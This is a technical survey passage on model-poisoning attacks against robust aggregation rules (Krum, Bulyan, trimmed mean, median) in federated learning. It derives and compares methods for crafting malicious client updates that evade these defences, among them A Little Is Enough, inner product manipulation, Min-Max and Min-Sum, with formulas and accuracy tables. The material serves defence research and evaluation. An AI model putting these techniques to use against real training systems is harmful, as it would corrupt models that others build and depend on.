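They attribute the difference between the two tasks to greater disagreement among clients on the harder task. They then compared aggregation rules on CIFAR-10, with about a fifth of the clients malicious and z = 1. They give the losses as a share of the original accuracy, so the last column below is converted from their figures.

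| Rule | Accuracy lost | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 28% | about 43% |
| Trimmed mean | 45% | about 33% |
| Bulyan | 52% | about 29% |
| Krum | 66% | about 20% |

The "trimmed mean" here averages the n − 2m values closest to the median, as Bulyan's second step does, rather than cutting a fixed number from each end. All three robust rules did worse than no defence. The plain average dilutes the shift, so if 24 per cent of the clients shift by 1.5 standard deviations, the average moves by only 0.36 standard deviations. Krum adopts the malicious vector whole, and it lost 33 per cent of its accuracy with only 5 per cent malicious clients. Bulyan first discards 2m updates, many of them honest. With 12 malicious clients out of 51, it keeps 27 updates, of which up to 12 can be malicious. These results may understate the harm, because the server kept the model from the round that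 scored best on the test images.

The ranking on MNIST was the same, with 12 malicious clients and z = 1.5. But neither experiment tested the formula. With 12 malicious clients among 51, the first version of the formula gives z = 0.60, and the version that counts only honest clients gives 0.36. Baruch and colleagues chose 1.5 to stay safely below 1.75, which comes from the example with twice as many malicious clients. The experiments therefore show that shifts of 1 to 1.5 standard deviations can defeat these rules, and that the attack does not depend on its value becoming the median.

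Krum's failure at z = 1.5 is harder to explain, because the average distances above give an honest update the lower, winning score of 74σ², against 84.5σ² for a malicious one. Krum may have failed because honest updates vary in length. A malicious copy's score includes distances to only the 26 nearest of the 39 honest clients, while the score of an honest client compared only with honest peers includes distances to 37 of the other 38, even distant ones.

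Baruch and colleagues also used the range within z standard deviations to hide a backdoor, a targeted version of the attack.

### Inner product manipulation

In the attack that Xie and colleagues propose in *Fall of Empires*, every malicious client sends

u = −εg

a negative multiple of the honest average, to make the inner product of g and the server's output negative. Under plain averaging this works only if ε exceeds (n − m)/m, which gives the earlier threshold of 4 for 20 per cent malicious clients and 1.5 for 40 per cent.

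Against Krum a much smaller ε is enough. The malicious vector contains no random error of its own, because the attacker computed it from an average. Its mean squared distance to an honest update is therefore

D = (1 + ε)²‖g‖² + σ²

while two honest updates are 2σ² apart. If ‖g‖ is half of σ and ε is 0.1, D is about 1.3σ², so the malicious vector is closer to the honest clients than they are to one another. With 20 malicious clients out of 100, these averages predict that Krum will select it whenever (1 + ε)‖g‖ is below about 1.28σ. At ε = 0.1 the server then moves the model backwards, slowly. The same updates under plain averaging would have left 78 per cent of the honest average.

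A large ε fails against Krum because it makes D large. According to Xie and colleagues, this is why Blanchard and colleagues, who tested only a very long opposite vector, had found Krum safe against such an attack.

The effect of ε is different for the median. Suppose 12 of 25 clients are malicious and all send −εgⱼ for parameter j. If at least one honest value lies on each side of −εgⱼ, the thirteenth value in order is malicious, so the median is −εgⱼ. If −εgⱼ lies beyond all the honest values, the median is the most extreme honest value on that side. Increasing ε therefore does more harm until −εgⱼ leaves the range of honest values, and has no further effect after that.

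Xie and colleagues trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with 25 clients, each using batches of 50 images, and repeated every run ten times. After training had made some progress, they began replacing randomly chosen honest updates in each round, 12 when testing the median and 11 when testing Krum.

| ε | Median, 12 of 25 malicious | Krum, 11 of 25 malicious |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | Withstood the attack | Not tested |
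| 0 | Stopped making progress | Not tested |
| 0.1 | Failed | Failed |
| 0.5 | Not tested | Failed |
| 1 | Not tested | Failed |
| 10 | Failed | Withstood the attack |

The calculations above fit these results. With ε = 0 the malicious clients send zeros, and the median is zero for every parameter on which the honest clients disagree about the sign. With a negative ε the malicious clients push in the correct direction. For Krum with 11 of 25 clients malicious, the average distances imply that Krum should fail while (1 + ε)‖g‖ is below about 3.3σ. This requires ‖g‖ to be below about 1.65σ for ε = 1, but below about 0.3σ for ε = 10.

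Xie and colleagues also prove that both rules can fail, but the proofs cover different conditions from the experiments. For the median with n = 2m + 1, the attacker can reverse the expected output if every |gⱼ| is smaller than σⱼ/√(n − m − 1), where σⱼ is now a lower limit on the spread that applies to every parameter. With 13 honest clients, this threshold is 0.29 standard deviations. The result holds for any distribution but is conservative for a normal one, where the smallest of 13 values lies on average 1.67 standard deviations below the mean. For Krum with n = 2m + 3, the theorem requires more than 2(ε + 2)²/ε² + 2 honest clients. At ε = 0.1 that is more than 884, while the experiment had 14. They note that these conditions are sufficient but not necessary.

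The experiments used nearly as many malicious clients as each rule allows. The median is much harder to reverse when only 20 of 100 clients are malicious, because they can lower it only to about the thirtieth-lowest of the 80 honest values, roughly 0.3 standard deviations below the honest mean. The attack then reverses only those parameters whose average gradient is smaller than this distance.

Xie and colleagues suggest why the median survived the flipped digit labels in Yin and colleagues' MNIST experiment. Wrong labels probably produce values on both sides of the honest ones, which leaves the median in place, whereas an effective attack puts all its values on one side.

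The names of these attacks do not always identify the method used. Bolatov and colleagues describe a "mimic" attack whose clients behave honestly for 50 rounds and then send −2 times the honest average, which is inner product manipulation with a delayed start.

Both attacks start from the honest average g and move along a fixed perturbation direction. One moves by z along the vector of standard deviations, and the other moves by 1 + ε along −g, since −εg equals g − (1 + ε)g. *Reconciling Communication Compression and Byzantine-Robustness in Distributed Learning* (2025) keeps both directions but searches for the scaling factor that moves the server's output farthest from the honest average.

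### When the assumptions fail

Both attacks require honest updates to differ enough to hide a harmful one. Robustness proofs, like the one for Krum, usually exclude that case. *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (Guerraoui, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) uses a condition from earlier work that σ² times a constant, which depends on the aggregation rule, must stay below ‖g‖². The paper proves that no rule can meet this condition once honest clients add random noise to protect their data. Adding such noise is the usual way to achieve differential privacy, which limits what anyone can infer about a single record. If each client adds noise of standard deviation τ to each parameter, σ² grows by dτ², and the attacker can shift its updates farther without standing out. Larger batches reduce the problem because they need less noise for the same privacy.

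A Little Is Enough also assumes normally distributed values. Karimireddy and colleagues consider this nearly true for standard image tasks with large batches. They expect several separate clusters of values when batches are small, and heavy tails in language tasks or when some classes are rare. One of their examples, a skewed distribution with density 3/x⁴ for x ≥ 1, has a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.87. For the attacker with 24 of 50 clients, the correct upward shift would be 0.98 standard deviations instead of 1.43. No honest value is more than 0.58 standard deviations below the mean, so a downward shift of 1.43 would put the malicious value below any possible honest value.

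But skewed data also harm the defence, since the median of that distribution is only 1.26. Karimireddy and colleagues also trained on a version of MNIST in which half the images belonged to one class, a quarter to the next, and so on. Even with no malicious clients, Krum and two median-based rules learned only the two most common classes.

An update can be ordinary in every coordinate and still be unusual as a whole. The malicious vector lies above the mean in all d coordinates. If the coordinates were independent, a server could divide each deviation by σⱼ and add up the results. With a million parameters, an honest client's total would typically be about 1,000 above or below zero, while the attacker's total at z = 1 would be a million. Real coordinates are correlated, which narrows the gap, and the server would have to estimate μⱼ and σⱼ from updates that include the malicious ones. Still,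 Baruch and colleagues' claim that the attack evades all existing defences holds only for rules that use distances or single coordinates. The NeurIPS reviewers also objected to the claim, and one pointed to DRACO, a defence in which clients compute gradients redundantly.

Another claimed advantage of the attack is that it works without seeing honest updates, because malicious clients can estimate μⱼ and σⱼ from their own data. Baruch and colleagues require only that the attacker control a representative portion of the clients, and a reviewer asked what that means. If all clients draw from the same data, the typical estimation errors can be calculated. With 12 malicious clients, the estimated mean is typically off by 0.29 standard deviations and the estimated spread by about 21 per cent. With three, the errors are 0.58 standard deviations and 50 per cent. The same reviewer noted that the evaluation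 did not state whether the 12 malicious clients could see the others' data. If they could, the experiments would not support the claim about partial knowledge.

Clients in federated learning rarely hold similar data. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) points out that most defences assume they do. Heterogeneity widens the spread of honest updates, which helps an attacker who can see them, but it also makes the attacker's own clients a poor sample. Bolatov and colleagues sorted MNIST by digit before dividing it among 20 clients, three of them malicious, so an attacker relying on those three would have seen only a few of the ten digits. They instead computed the mean and spread from all the honest clients, and they set z = 1, although the formula gives 0.07.

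## Searching for one scaling factor along a fixed direction

A scaling factor chosen by hand can be badly wrong. In the experiments on inner product manipulation, ε = 10 was harmless against Krum, while ε = 0.1 defeated it. An attacker who knows the aggregation rule can instead search for a factor by running the rule on their own computer with a trial value, checking the output and trying another. Each trial requires one aggregation, and a search needs perhaps twenty trials.

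### A halving search against Krum

Krum outputs one of the submitted updates unaltered, so the attacker wants it to select a malicious update that does as much harm as possible. Fang and colleagues start from their directed deviation, sᵀ(w − w′), which measures how far the attack pushes the parameters against the direction they would have moved without it. They then make two approximations.

The first puts the malicious model on a line through x, the model that the server sent out at the start of the round:

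w′ = x − λs, with λ > 0

The attack moves every parameter by the same amount, λ, in the direction opposite to its normal update. Fang and colleagues also tried starting the search from the model Krum would have selected without the attack, but this did less damage.

In the second approximation, the other m − 1 malicious clients send copies of w′. Each copy is a neighbour at distance zero, so w′ needs only n − 2m − 1 honest neighbours instead of n − m − 2. With 20 malicious clients out of 100, it needs 59 instead of 78.

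The directed deviation is now sᵀ(w − x) + λd. The attacker cannot change the first term or d, so the problem reduces to finding the largest λ for which Krum still selects w′.

Fang and colleagues prove an upper bound on λ, which gives the search a starting point. Let S be the lowest score that any honest client would get if it counted only honest neighbours, and let R be the distance from x to the farthest honest model. The malicious model lies λ√d from x, so if λ√d is larger than R, it is at least λ√d − R away from every honest model. Its score is then at least (n − 2m − 1)(λ√d − R)². Krum selects it only if this is no more than S, which gives

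λ ≤ (√(S/(n − 2m − 1)) + R)/√d

The attacker starts with λ at this bound and runs Krum. If Krum selects an honest model, the attacker halves λ and tries again, giving up once λ is below 0.00001. If λ starts at 1, the search takes at most 17 trials. With a million parameters, λ = 0.00001 still moves the model by a distance of 0.01.

The seven honest values used earlier (0.2, 0.5, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.2 and 2.0) can be treated as changes to a single parameter. They all increase it, so the four malicious clients send −λ. With S = 0.59 and R = 2.0, the bound on λ is 2.54. Krum rejects λ = 2.54, 1.27, 0.64 and 0.32, and accepts 0.16. The largest value it would accept is 0.172, so the search gets close to the maximum. In other cases it can miss almost half of the possible shift, because it stops at the first factor that works.

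A server can easily spot identical models, so the attacker finally replaces the copies with random vectors within a distance of 0.01 of w′.

An attacker with partial knowledge estimates s from the m models its own clients would honestly have sent. It then looks for the largest λ at which Krum would select w′ from a set containing only w′ and those m models. If no λ works, it adds more copies of w′ to the set, one at a time, until some λ does.

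### An exact solution for the trimmed mean

Attacking the trimmed mean requires no search for a scaling factor. The trimmed mean treats each parameter separately, and the directed deviation is a sum over parameters, so the attacker can maximise the deviation of each parameter on its own. Because the trimmed mean never rises when one of its inputs falls, the m malicious clients push a parameter as far as possible by sending values below every honest one to lower it, or above every honest one to raise it.

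Suppose five honest clients send 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, which average 1.0. Two malicious clients join them, and the server trims the two lowest and two highest values before averaging. If both malicious values are below 0.8, the server discards them along with 1.1 and 1.2, then averages the remaining 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0 to get 0.9. No other pair of malicious values gives a lower result, and sending 0.7 works as well as sending −1,000. The harm comes from the server discarding the two highest honest values while keeping the lowest ones.

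When the server trims b = m values from each end, the worst possible output is the average of the n − 2m lowest (or highest) honest values. If those values follow a normal distribution and 20 of 100 clients are malicious, an attack can move the output by up to 0.42 standard deviations, compared with about 0.3 for the median. Heavier trimming brings the trimmed mean closer to the median, and Fang and colleagues found that their attack weakened as b grew, although the error without an attack rose slightly.

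Since the exact values don't matter, Fang and colleagues keep them close to the honest range to avoid detection. With full knowledge, they draw each value at random between the most extreme honest value and either twice or half that value, whichever lies outside the honest range. With partial knowledge, they estimate the mean and standard deviation from the clients they control and place the values three to four standard deviations from the mean. If 80 honest clients have normally distributed values, a value three standard deviations from the mean lies beyond all of theirs with 90 per cent probability, and a value four standard deviations away does so with 99.8 per cent probability.

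The weaker attacker loses more by misjudging the direction. In a test on MNIST, it estimated the sign correctly for 76 per cent of the parameters with 100 clients, and for 72 per cent with 50. A wrong sign pushes the parameter in the direction training was already moving it. If every parameter can move equally far, the 24 per cent of wrong signs in the 100-client case cancel an equal share of the correct ones, leaving about half of the full directed deviation.

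### How much damage the 2019 attacks did

Fang and colleagues tested these attacks with 100 clients, 20 of them malicious in every round, and averaged the results over 50 runs. The clients' data were moderately heterogeneous, with half of the images of each class going to one particular group of clients. The server knew the number of malicious clients and set b to match, which favours the defence. Besides MNIST, they used Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing), CH-MNIST (tissue samples from patients with colorectal cancer) and a small table of measurements for diagnosing breast cancer. The error rates below are for neural networks and are listed in the order no attack, partial knowledge, full knowledge.

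| Dataset | Krum | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.11, 0.75, 0.77 | 0.06, 0.14, 0.23 | 0.06, 0.28, 0.32 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.16, 0.90, 0.91 | 0.10, 0.26, 0.28 | 0.09, 0.21, 0.29 |
| CH-MNIST | 0.29, 0.73, 0.81 | 0.17, 0.69, 0.69 | 0.17, 0.57, 0.63 |
| Breast cancer | 0.03, 0.17, 0.17 | 0.02, 0.14, 0.15 | 0.03, 0.17, 0.18 |

Random guessing among ten classes gives an error of 0.90, so Krum's model for Fashion-MNIST had become useless. The other two rules resisted the attack better on both ten-class datasets, probably because their output always mixes many clients' values, but they also failed on the tissue samples.

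Random malicious updates, drawn from a normal distribution fitted to the clients' models, usually had little effect on the error. The largest increase was from 0.17 to 0.25, under the trimmed mean on CH-MNIST. Data poisoning was also weak. On a subset of 6,000 MNIST images, Fang and colleagues ran an optimiser for ten days on a graphics card to design 240 harmful training examples. Under the trimmed mean, these raised the error from 0.12 to 0.13 at most, while direct manipulation of the models raised it to 0.32.

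An attack designed for one aggregation rule does not always work against another. In tests with logistic regression on MNIST, where the attacker had partial knowledge, the attack designed for the trimmed mean raised the median's error from 0.13 to 0.20 but left Krum's at 0.14. The attack designed for Krum raised the trimmed mean's error only from 0.12 to 0.15. It had more effect on Bulyan, which uses Krum for its first step, raising the error from 0.14 to 0.36, or to 0.38 when the attacker had full knowledge.

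### One formula for many attacks

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr turned the one-number search into a general method, in the paper that also introduced a defence called divide-and-conquer. All malicious clients send

u = g + λp

where g is the average of the honest updates the attacker knows, and p is one of three perturbation directions.

| Direction | Value for parameter j | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse unit vector | −gⱼ/‖g‖ | Shrinks the honest average, then reverses it |
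| Inverse standard deviation | −σⱼ | Lowers every value, most where clients disagree most |
| Inverse sign | −1 if gⱼ is positive, +1 if negative | Moves every value equally far against the honest average |

Inner product manipulation follows the inverse unit vector, and A Little Is Enough moves along the same line as the inverse standard deviation. Scaling factors for different directions are not comparable because the vectors differ in length: the inverse unit vector has length 1, the inverse standard deviation has length σ, and the inverse sign vector has length √d.

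The inverse sign perturbation resembles the Krum attack by Fang and colleagues, but their attack starts from the received model, which corresponds to an update of zero, so even a tiny λ reverses the sign of every parameter's update. An attacker who starts from the honest average reverses the sign for parameter j only when λ exceeds |gⱼ|, where gⱼ is the average update for that parameter. But this malicious update starts in the middle of the honest ones, so Krum can still select it at a larger λ. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr describe the older attack as starting from the honest average. If they also implemented it that way, their Krum comparison used a different attack from the published one.

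For a known rule, the attacker chooses λ to suit how the rule works:

- Against Krum, the attacker wants the largest λ at which Krum still selects a malicious update.
- Against Multi-Krum and Bulyan, which first build a selection of updates, the attacker wants the largest λ at which all m malicious updates enter the selection. This also keeps the number of honest updates in it low.
- Against the trimmed mean and the median, the attacker wants the λ that moves the server's output farthest from g.

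Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's attack on a filter proposed by Fang and colleagues needs no search. The filter computes the model with and without each client's update, then removes the m updates that most harm the model's performance on data held by the server. The attackers send enormous malicious vectors. The robust rule inside the filter ignores these, so leaving one out barely changes the model, all updates get nearly the same score, and some malicious ones survive. In Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's tests, this reduced the models' accuracy to that of random guessing. But the argument seems to hold only if the server takes a plain average of the surviving updates. Fang and colleagues apply a robust rule to them instead, which would limit the damage.

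### Min-Max and Min-Sum

An attacker who does not know the aggregation rule cannot run it. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr reason that most robust rules remove or weaken updates that lie far from the others, so the attacker should push its update as far as possible while keeping it no more unusual than some honest client's. They propose two versions of this limit, both computed from only the N honest updates u₁, …, u_N that the attacker knows.

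Min-Max requires the malicious update to be no farther from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other:

maxᵢ ‖u − uᵢ‖ ≤ maxᵢ,ⱼ ‖uᵢ − uⱼ‖

Min-Sum compares sums of squared distances. The malicious update's sum must not exceed that of the most isolated honest update:

Σᵢ ‖u − uᵢ‖² ≤ maxᵢ Σⱼ ‖uᵢ − uⱼ‖²

The attacker takes the largest λ that satisfies the chosen limit.

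Min-Sum has a simple solution. For any vector v, the sum of squared distances to the honest updates splits into two parts:

Σᵢ ‖v − uᵢ‖² = N‖v − g‖² + Σᵢ ‖uᵢ − g‖²

The cross terms vanish because deviations from an average add up to zero. The second part does not depend on v, so it appears on both sides of the Min-Sum limit and cancels. What remains is

‖u − g‖ ≤ maxᵢ ‖uᵢ − g‖

At the largest allowed λ, the two sides of the Min-Sum constraint are equal, so the malicious update is exactly as far from the honest average as the farthest honest update is, whatever the direction. The attacker can therefore calculate λ = maxᵢ ‖uᵢ − g‖/‖p‖ without a search.

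Min-Sum's update does not always stay closer to the honest average, although Shejwalkar and Houmansadr say it does because they consider Min-Sum the stricter of the two. Suppose four honest clients send 0, 0, 0 and 4 for a single parameter, so that g = 1, and the attacker pushes down.

| | Limit | Largest factor | Malicious value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min-Max | At most 4 from every honest value | 1 | 0 |
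| Min-Sum | At most 3 from the average | 3 | −2 |

Min-Max stops at 0 because the malicious value is already 4 away from the honest outlier on the opposite side. Min-Sum moves the malicious value three times as far, outside the honest range.

Min-Max lets the attacker move farther than Min-Sum does when honest updates differ along one line and the attacker moves at right angles to it. For example, if the honest updates are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), their average is (0, 0), and an attacker moving from there along the second coordinate can go a distance of 1.73 under Min-Max but only 1 under Min-Sum.

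With many parameters and independent random errors, Min-Max and Min-Sum should nearly coincide, because the honest updates' deviations from their mean are almost perpendicular to one another and to p. Min-Sum then places the malicious update as far from the mean as the farthest honest update, and Min-Max places it about as far as the second farthest. In experiments, the two attacks often do very different amounts of damage, which suggests that real clients' updates differ along shared directions.

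The experiments also do not show that either attack is generally stronger. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr find Min-Sum more harmful against Krum and Bulyan, and Min-Max more harmful against Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Byzantine-robust Federated Learning through Collaborative Malicious Gradient Filtering*, tested both attacks with the inverse standard deviation and 50 clients, ten of them malicious. They used image data and AG-News, a set of news articles sorted into four topics. The table gives the best test accuracy in per cent with no attack, under Min-Max and under Min-Sum, in that order.

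| Dataset | Multi-Krum | Bulyan |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.2, 52.8, 27.3 | 99.1, 52.5, 52.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 87.9, 40.1, 47.4 | 88.8, 59.7, 43.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 93.1, 21.2, 38.2 | 92.8, 29.9, 37.8 |
| AG-News | 88.9, 53.5, 32.5 | 88.2, 47.8, 51.3 |

Against Multi-Krum, Min-Max did more damage on two datasets and Min-Sum on the other two. Which attack did more damage also varied against Bulyan. A test of a defence should therefore include both attacks.

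### When the search finds the best factor

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's search algorithm is finer than plain halving. It starts with a large λ and reduces it until the malicious update meets the condition, for example until Krum selects it. It then raises λ until the condition fails, and keeps alternating in this way. Each step is half as long as the last, and the search stops when λ hardly changes.

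The printed version of the algorithm seems to contain a slip. Its first step is a quarter of the starting value, and each later step is half the previous one. The steps add up to half the starting value, so a search that starts at 10 never tries a factor below 5. A first step of half the starting value would fix this, and the experiments probably used something like it. If someone tests a defence with the algorithm as printed, the attack may find no valid factor, which would make the defence look better than it is.

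Even a correct version of the search is guaranteed to find the largest valid factor only if acceptance is monotone, meaning that if the condition holds for some λ, it also holds for every smaller one. Both rule-independent attacks have this property. For Min-Sum, it follows from the formula above. For Min-Max, λ = 0 is valid because the average is never farther from an honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other. The distance from the malicious update to each honest update is a convex function of λ, so the valid factors form a single interval. The attacker can also find the end of that interval directly by solving one quadratic equation per honest update.

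Krum's acceptance is not monotone in the scaling factor λ. In this example, the seven honest values are the same as before, with an average of 0.9, and four malicious clients each send 0.9 − λ.

| λ | Malicious value | Krum selects |
|---|---|---|
| Just below 0.7 | Just above 0.2 | The malicious value |
| Between 0.7 and 1.0 | Between 0.2 and −0.1 | The honest value 0.2 |
| Between 1.0 and 1.07 | Between −0.1 and −0.17 | The malicious value |
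| Above 1.07 | Below −0.17 | An honest value |

Krum rejects the malicious value in the second row because the honest 0.2 has four malicious values close to it, while each malicious value has only three other copies nearby and must also count the honest 0.5, which is farther away. A search that starts at λ = 10 and repeatedly halves it finds that 0.625 works, then closes in on 0.7. The resulting malicious value is about 0.2, so the search misses −0.17, which would have reversed the parameter. Such gaps are probably rarer with many parameters, since honest updates seldom lie close to the malicious ones.

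For the trimmed mean and the median, the attacker compares distances and has no yes-or-no condition to check, so the published algorithm does not apply directly. Trying several factors is enough, because the aggregation rule's output stops changing once the malicious values are outside the range of honest values in every coordinate.

### Formula attacks with a searched factor

Researchers now apply the same search to the older formula attacks when they test defences. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx, 2026) includes variants of A Little Is Enough and inner product manipulation that use a line search to find the scale with the greatest impact. A line search tries different values of one number along a fixed direction. The 2025 paper on compressed communication mentioned earlier does the same.

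In these versions, z no longer depends only on the numbers of clients, and nobody has to pick ε in advance. In the example with seven honest values and four malicious clients, inner product manipulation sets the malicious value to −0.9ε. Krum selects this value only when ε is between 0.11 and 0.19, so a test with ε fixed at 0.5 would wrongly suggest that Krum is safe. The median outputs 0.5 for every positive ε.

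Searching for the factor also makes comparisons between aggregation rules fairer, because a fixed factor may happen to work well against one rule and not another. The search makes the attack stronger only by the measure it maximises, which is normally the effect on a single round.

Gaucher and colleagues trained a logistic regression model on MNIST with 40 honest clients and one malicious client. The server used an aggregation rule that limits the influence of distant updates. Under the version of A Little Is Enough that searches for the scaling factor, the training loss levelled off above its minimum, as their theory predicts when clients have different data.

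### How much damage the searched attacks did

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr tested their attacks on four datasets, with 20 per cent of clients malicious. CIFAR-10 had 50 clients, MNIST 100 and Purchase 80, and the clients in each of these three drew their data from the same pool. FEMNIST, which contains handwritten characters from 3,400 people, had one client per person, and the server picked 60 clients per round. They measured damage as the drop in the highest accuracy the model reached during a run, averaged over three runs.

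The results below are for AlexNet, an image-recognition network, trained on CIFAR-10, with an attacker who sees all the honest updates. The "2019 attack" is the one by Fang and colleagues, and "tailored" is the search against the known rule. The first column of figures is in per cent and the others are in percentage points.

| Rule | Accuracy without attack | Loss: 2019 attack | Loss: tailored | Loss: A Little Is Enough | Loss: Min-Max | Loss: Min-Sum |
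|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 53.5 | 21.8 | 43.6 | 9.9 | 17.4 | 30.1 |
| Multi-Krum | 67.6 | 12.6 | 36.8 | 20.5 | 27.8 | 30.8 |
| Bulyan | 66.9 | 12.3 | 45.6 | 33.8 | 35.5 | 44.5 |
| Trimmed mean | 67.7 | 15.8 | 45.8 | 22.8 | 41.6 | 33.5 |
| Median | 65.5 | 12.9 | 40.9 | 20.7 | 34.7 | 39.6 |

The tailored attack left Krum no more accurate on CIFAR-10 than random guessing, which gets 10 per cent. Even the weakest attacker, who knew neither the rule nor the honest updates, lowered accuracy by between 30 and 41 points under each of the five rules with the better of Min-Max and Min-Sum. Partial knowledge worked nearly as well as full knowledge on CIFAR-10 because all clients had similar data. On FEMNIST, where every client has different handwriting, the tailored attack lowered Krum's accuracy by 30.0 points with full knowledge but only 2.9 with partial knowledge.

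The attacks were less effective on MNIST, where the tailored attack lowered accuracy by 33.9 points under Krum, but only 11.0 under the trimmed mean, 7.5 under Bulyan and 4.4 under the median. The attacks also weakened when the server sampled clients. With ten of the 50 CIFAR-10 clients in each round, accuracy under the trimmed mean fell by 14.0 points instead of 45.8, because many rounds included few or no malicious clients.

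The best direction for the attack depended on the dataset. It was the inverse sign on MNIST and the inverse unit vector on Purchase. On CIFAR-10, the inverse standard deviation worked best against every aggregation rule except Krum, where the inverse unit vector did more damage. Against Multi-Krum on CIFAR-10 with AlexNet, the inverse standard deviation lowered accuracy by 36.8 points, compared with 16.3 for the inverse sign and 14.2 for the inverse unit vector.

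A poorly chosen direction can even help the defender. On MNIST with Krum, the inverse unit vector raised accuracy by 4.7 points, probably because Krum normally outputs a single client's noisy update. If λ is smaller than ‖g‖, the malicious update is a shortened copy of the honest average, which still points the right way and contains much less noise. The same effect may explain why A Little Is Enough raised Krum's accuracy on Purchase by 15.8 points, though Shejwalkar and Houmansadr attribute that gain to the small size of the added noise, which they say acts as regularisation.

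An attacker cannot know the final accuracy in advance, so Shejwalkar and Houmansadr have it choose a direction by simulation. An attacker that controls 20 malicious clients uses its own data to simulate a small system of 20 honest and four malicious clients, tries all three directions, and uses the most harmful one in the real attack. In their tests, the most harmful direction in the simulation was also the most harmful in the real system.

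### Why a search beat an exact solution

Fang and colleagues solved their optimisation problem exactly for the trimmed mean, but searching for a single scaling factor still produced a far more damaging attack. The search-based attack lowered accuracy by 45.8 points on CIFAR-10, compared with 15.8 for Fang and colleagues' attack, and by 11.0 points on MNIST, compared with 1.8. The Purchase figures given earlier show a similar gap. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr attribute the difference to their objective, which is to move the output as far as possible, and to their choice of the most harmful direction.

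The choice of direction is a good explanation for the CIFAR-10 result. The older attack is exact only for the directed deviation within one round, so another attack can beat it over a whole training run. The older attack pushes each parameter against its current honest movement. When gradients are noisy, that movement often changes sign, so pushes from different rounds partly cancel. Pushing along the inverse standard deviation lowers every gradient value in every round, so the errors accumulate. A Little Is Enough also pushes along the standard deviations, and without any search it lowered the trimmed mean's accuracy by 22.8 points, more than the older attack did.

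This explanation does not work for MNIST and Purchase. The best directions there were the inverse sign and the inverse unit vector, which both push each parameter against the honest average, as the older attack does. When b = m, the server discards all the malicious values if λ is large enough to take them outside the honest range. Its output is then the same as under the exact attack, except for the few parameters where the average and the trimmed mean of the honest values have different signs. A smaller λ moves the output less, so the search's better results could not have come from better optimisation.

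The two attacks may have been implemented slightly differently. For example, Fang and colleagues define their signs for models, while the clients in the later tests send gradients, which point the opposite way. An attack with that sign wrong would do almost no harm, but we can't tell from the published figures whether this happened. Giving both attacks the same honest updates and comparing the server's outputs would show whether it did.

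A smaller λ may do more lasting damage even though it moves the output less in each round. The FEMNIST results give some support for this. Against the trimmed mean, the tailored attack lowered accuracy by 24.3 points with full knowledge and 20.1 with partial knowledge. Min-Max and Min-Sum are not tailored to the rule and limit how far the malicious updates go. Min-Max lowered accuracy by 29.7 points with full knowledge and 24.7 with partial knowledge, and Min-Sum by 26.8 and 25.2. If all these attacks used the same direction, the one that moved the output farthest in each round did the least damage overall.

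## Choosing the direction, the coordinates or the client to copy

Under the Min-Sum limit, an attacker can move equally far from the honest average in any direction. A line search uses that distance in one direction chosen beforehand. In other attacks, the attacker also searches for where to aim, by selecting a few parameters, copying an honest client, hiding in a dense group of clients, or training the whole vector to do harm. Only the last needs much more computation than a line search.

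### One parameter, moved very far

El Mhamdi and colleagues put the entire perturbation into a single parameter. Every malicious client sends

u = g + γe

where e is 1 for the chosen parameter and 0 for all the others. Any parameter will do, so the attacker searches only for the largest γ at which the server still selects u. This is a line search like the earlier ones, and it costs the same. The difference is in how far that one parameter can move.

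Suppose the honest values of each parameter have the same standard deviation s. An honest update then typically lies σ = s√d from the average. The squared distance between two honest updates averages 2σ², while the squared distance from the malicious update to an honest one averages σ² + γ². The two are equal when

γ = σ = s√d

In a model with a million parameters, the attacker can move one parameter by 1,000 standard deviations and be no farther from the honest clients than they are from one another. A Little Is Enough with z = 1 moves every parameter by one standard deviation, which gives a perturbation of the same length, so a rule that measures only Euclidean distance cannot distinguish the two perturbations.

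Against Krum the attacker can go farther still, because each of the identical malicious updates needs only n − 2m − 1 honest neighbours. On average it gets the lowest score as long as

(n − 2m − 1)(σ² + γ²) < (n − m − 2) · 2σ²

When n = 2m + 3, this simplifies to γ < σ√m. El Mhamdi and colleagues derive an estimate for Krum that also grows with a root of m and a root of d. They tested the attack on MNIST with 57 clients, 27 of them malicious, and a network of about 80,000 parameters. With these values, the limit is about 1,470 standard deviations.

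A jump of that size can move the model into a region that ordinary training cannot get it out of. In the MNIST test, the attack lasted for only the first 50 of 1,000 rounds, but the model trained with Krum had not recovered by the end. The same happened with the medoid, the update with the smallest total distance to the others. On CIFAR-10, with 18 of 39 clients malicious throughout, accuracy with Krum was 33 per cent lower after 1,000 rounds, and the medoid produced no useful model. The model did recover under a slow rule that averages the most tightly clustered group of updates, but El Mhamdi and colleagues could test that rule with only 11 clients.

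The damage depends on the learning rate, which multiplies the jump. With 9 of 39 clients malicious on MNIST, Krum and the medoid failed at an initial rate of 1 but withstood the attack at 0.2, though they learned more slowly. Bulyan, which also checks each coordinate, was unaffected.

The attack should be almost harmless against the median and the trimmed mean. Both rules keep the chosen parameter within the honest range, and the malicious clients send the honest average for every other parameter, which helps the server. If a server instead measures distance by the largest difference in any one coordinate, the attacker does better by shifting every parameter at once.

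### A few thousand sensitive weights

Özfatura, Özfatura and colleagues (2024), in *Aggressive, Imperceptible, or Both*, look for a compromise between moving one parameter very far and moving all of them slightly. In their hybrid sparse attack, the malicious clients send

gⱼ − z₁σⱼ for most parameters, and gⱼ − z₂σⱼ for a chosen few

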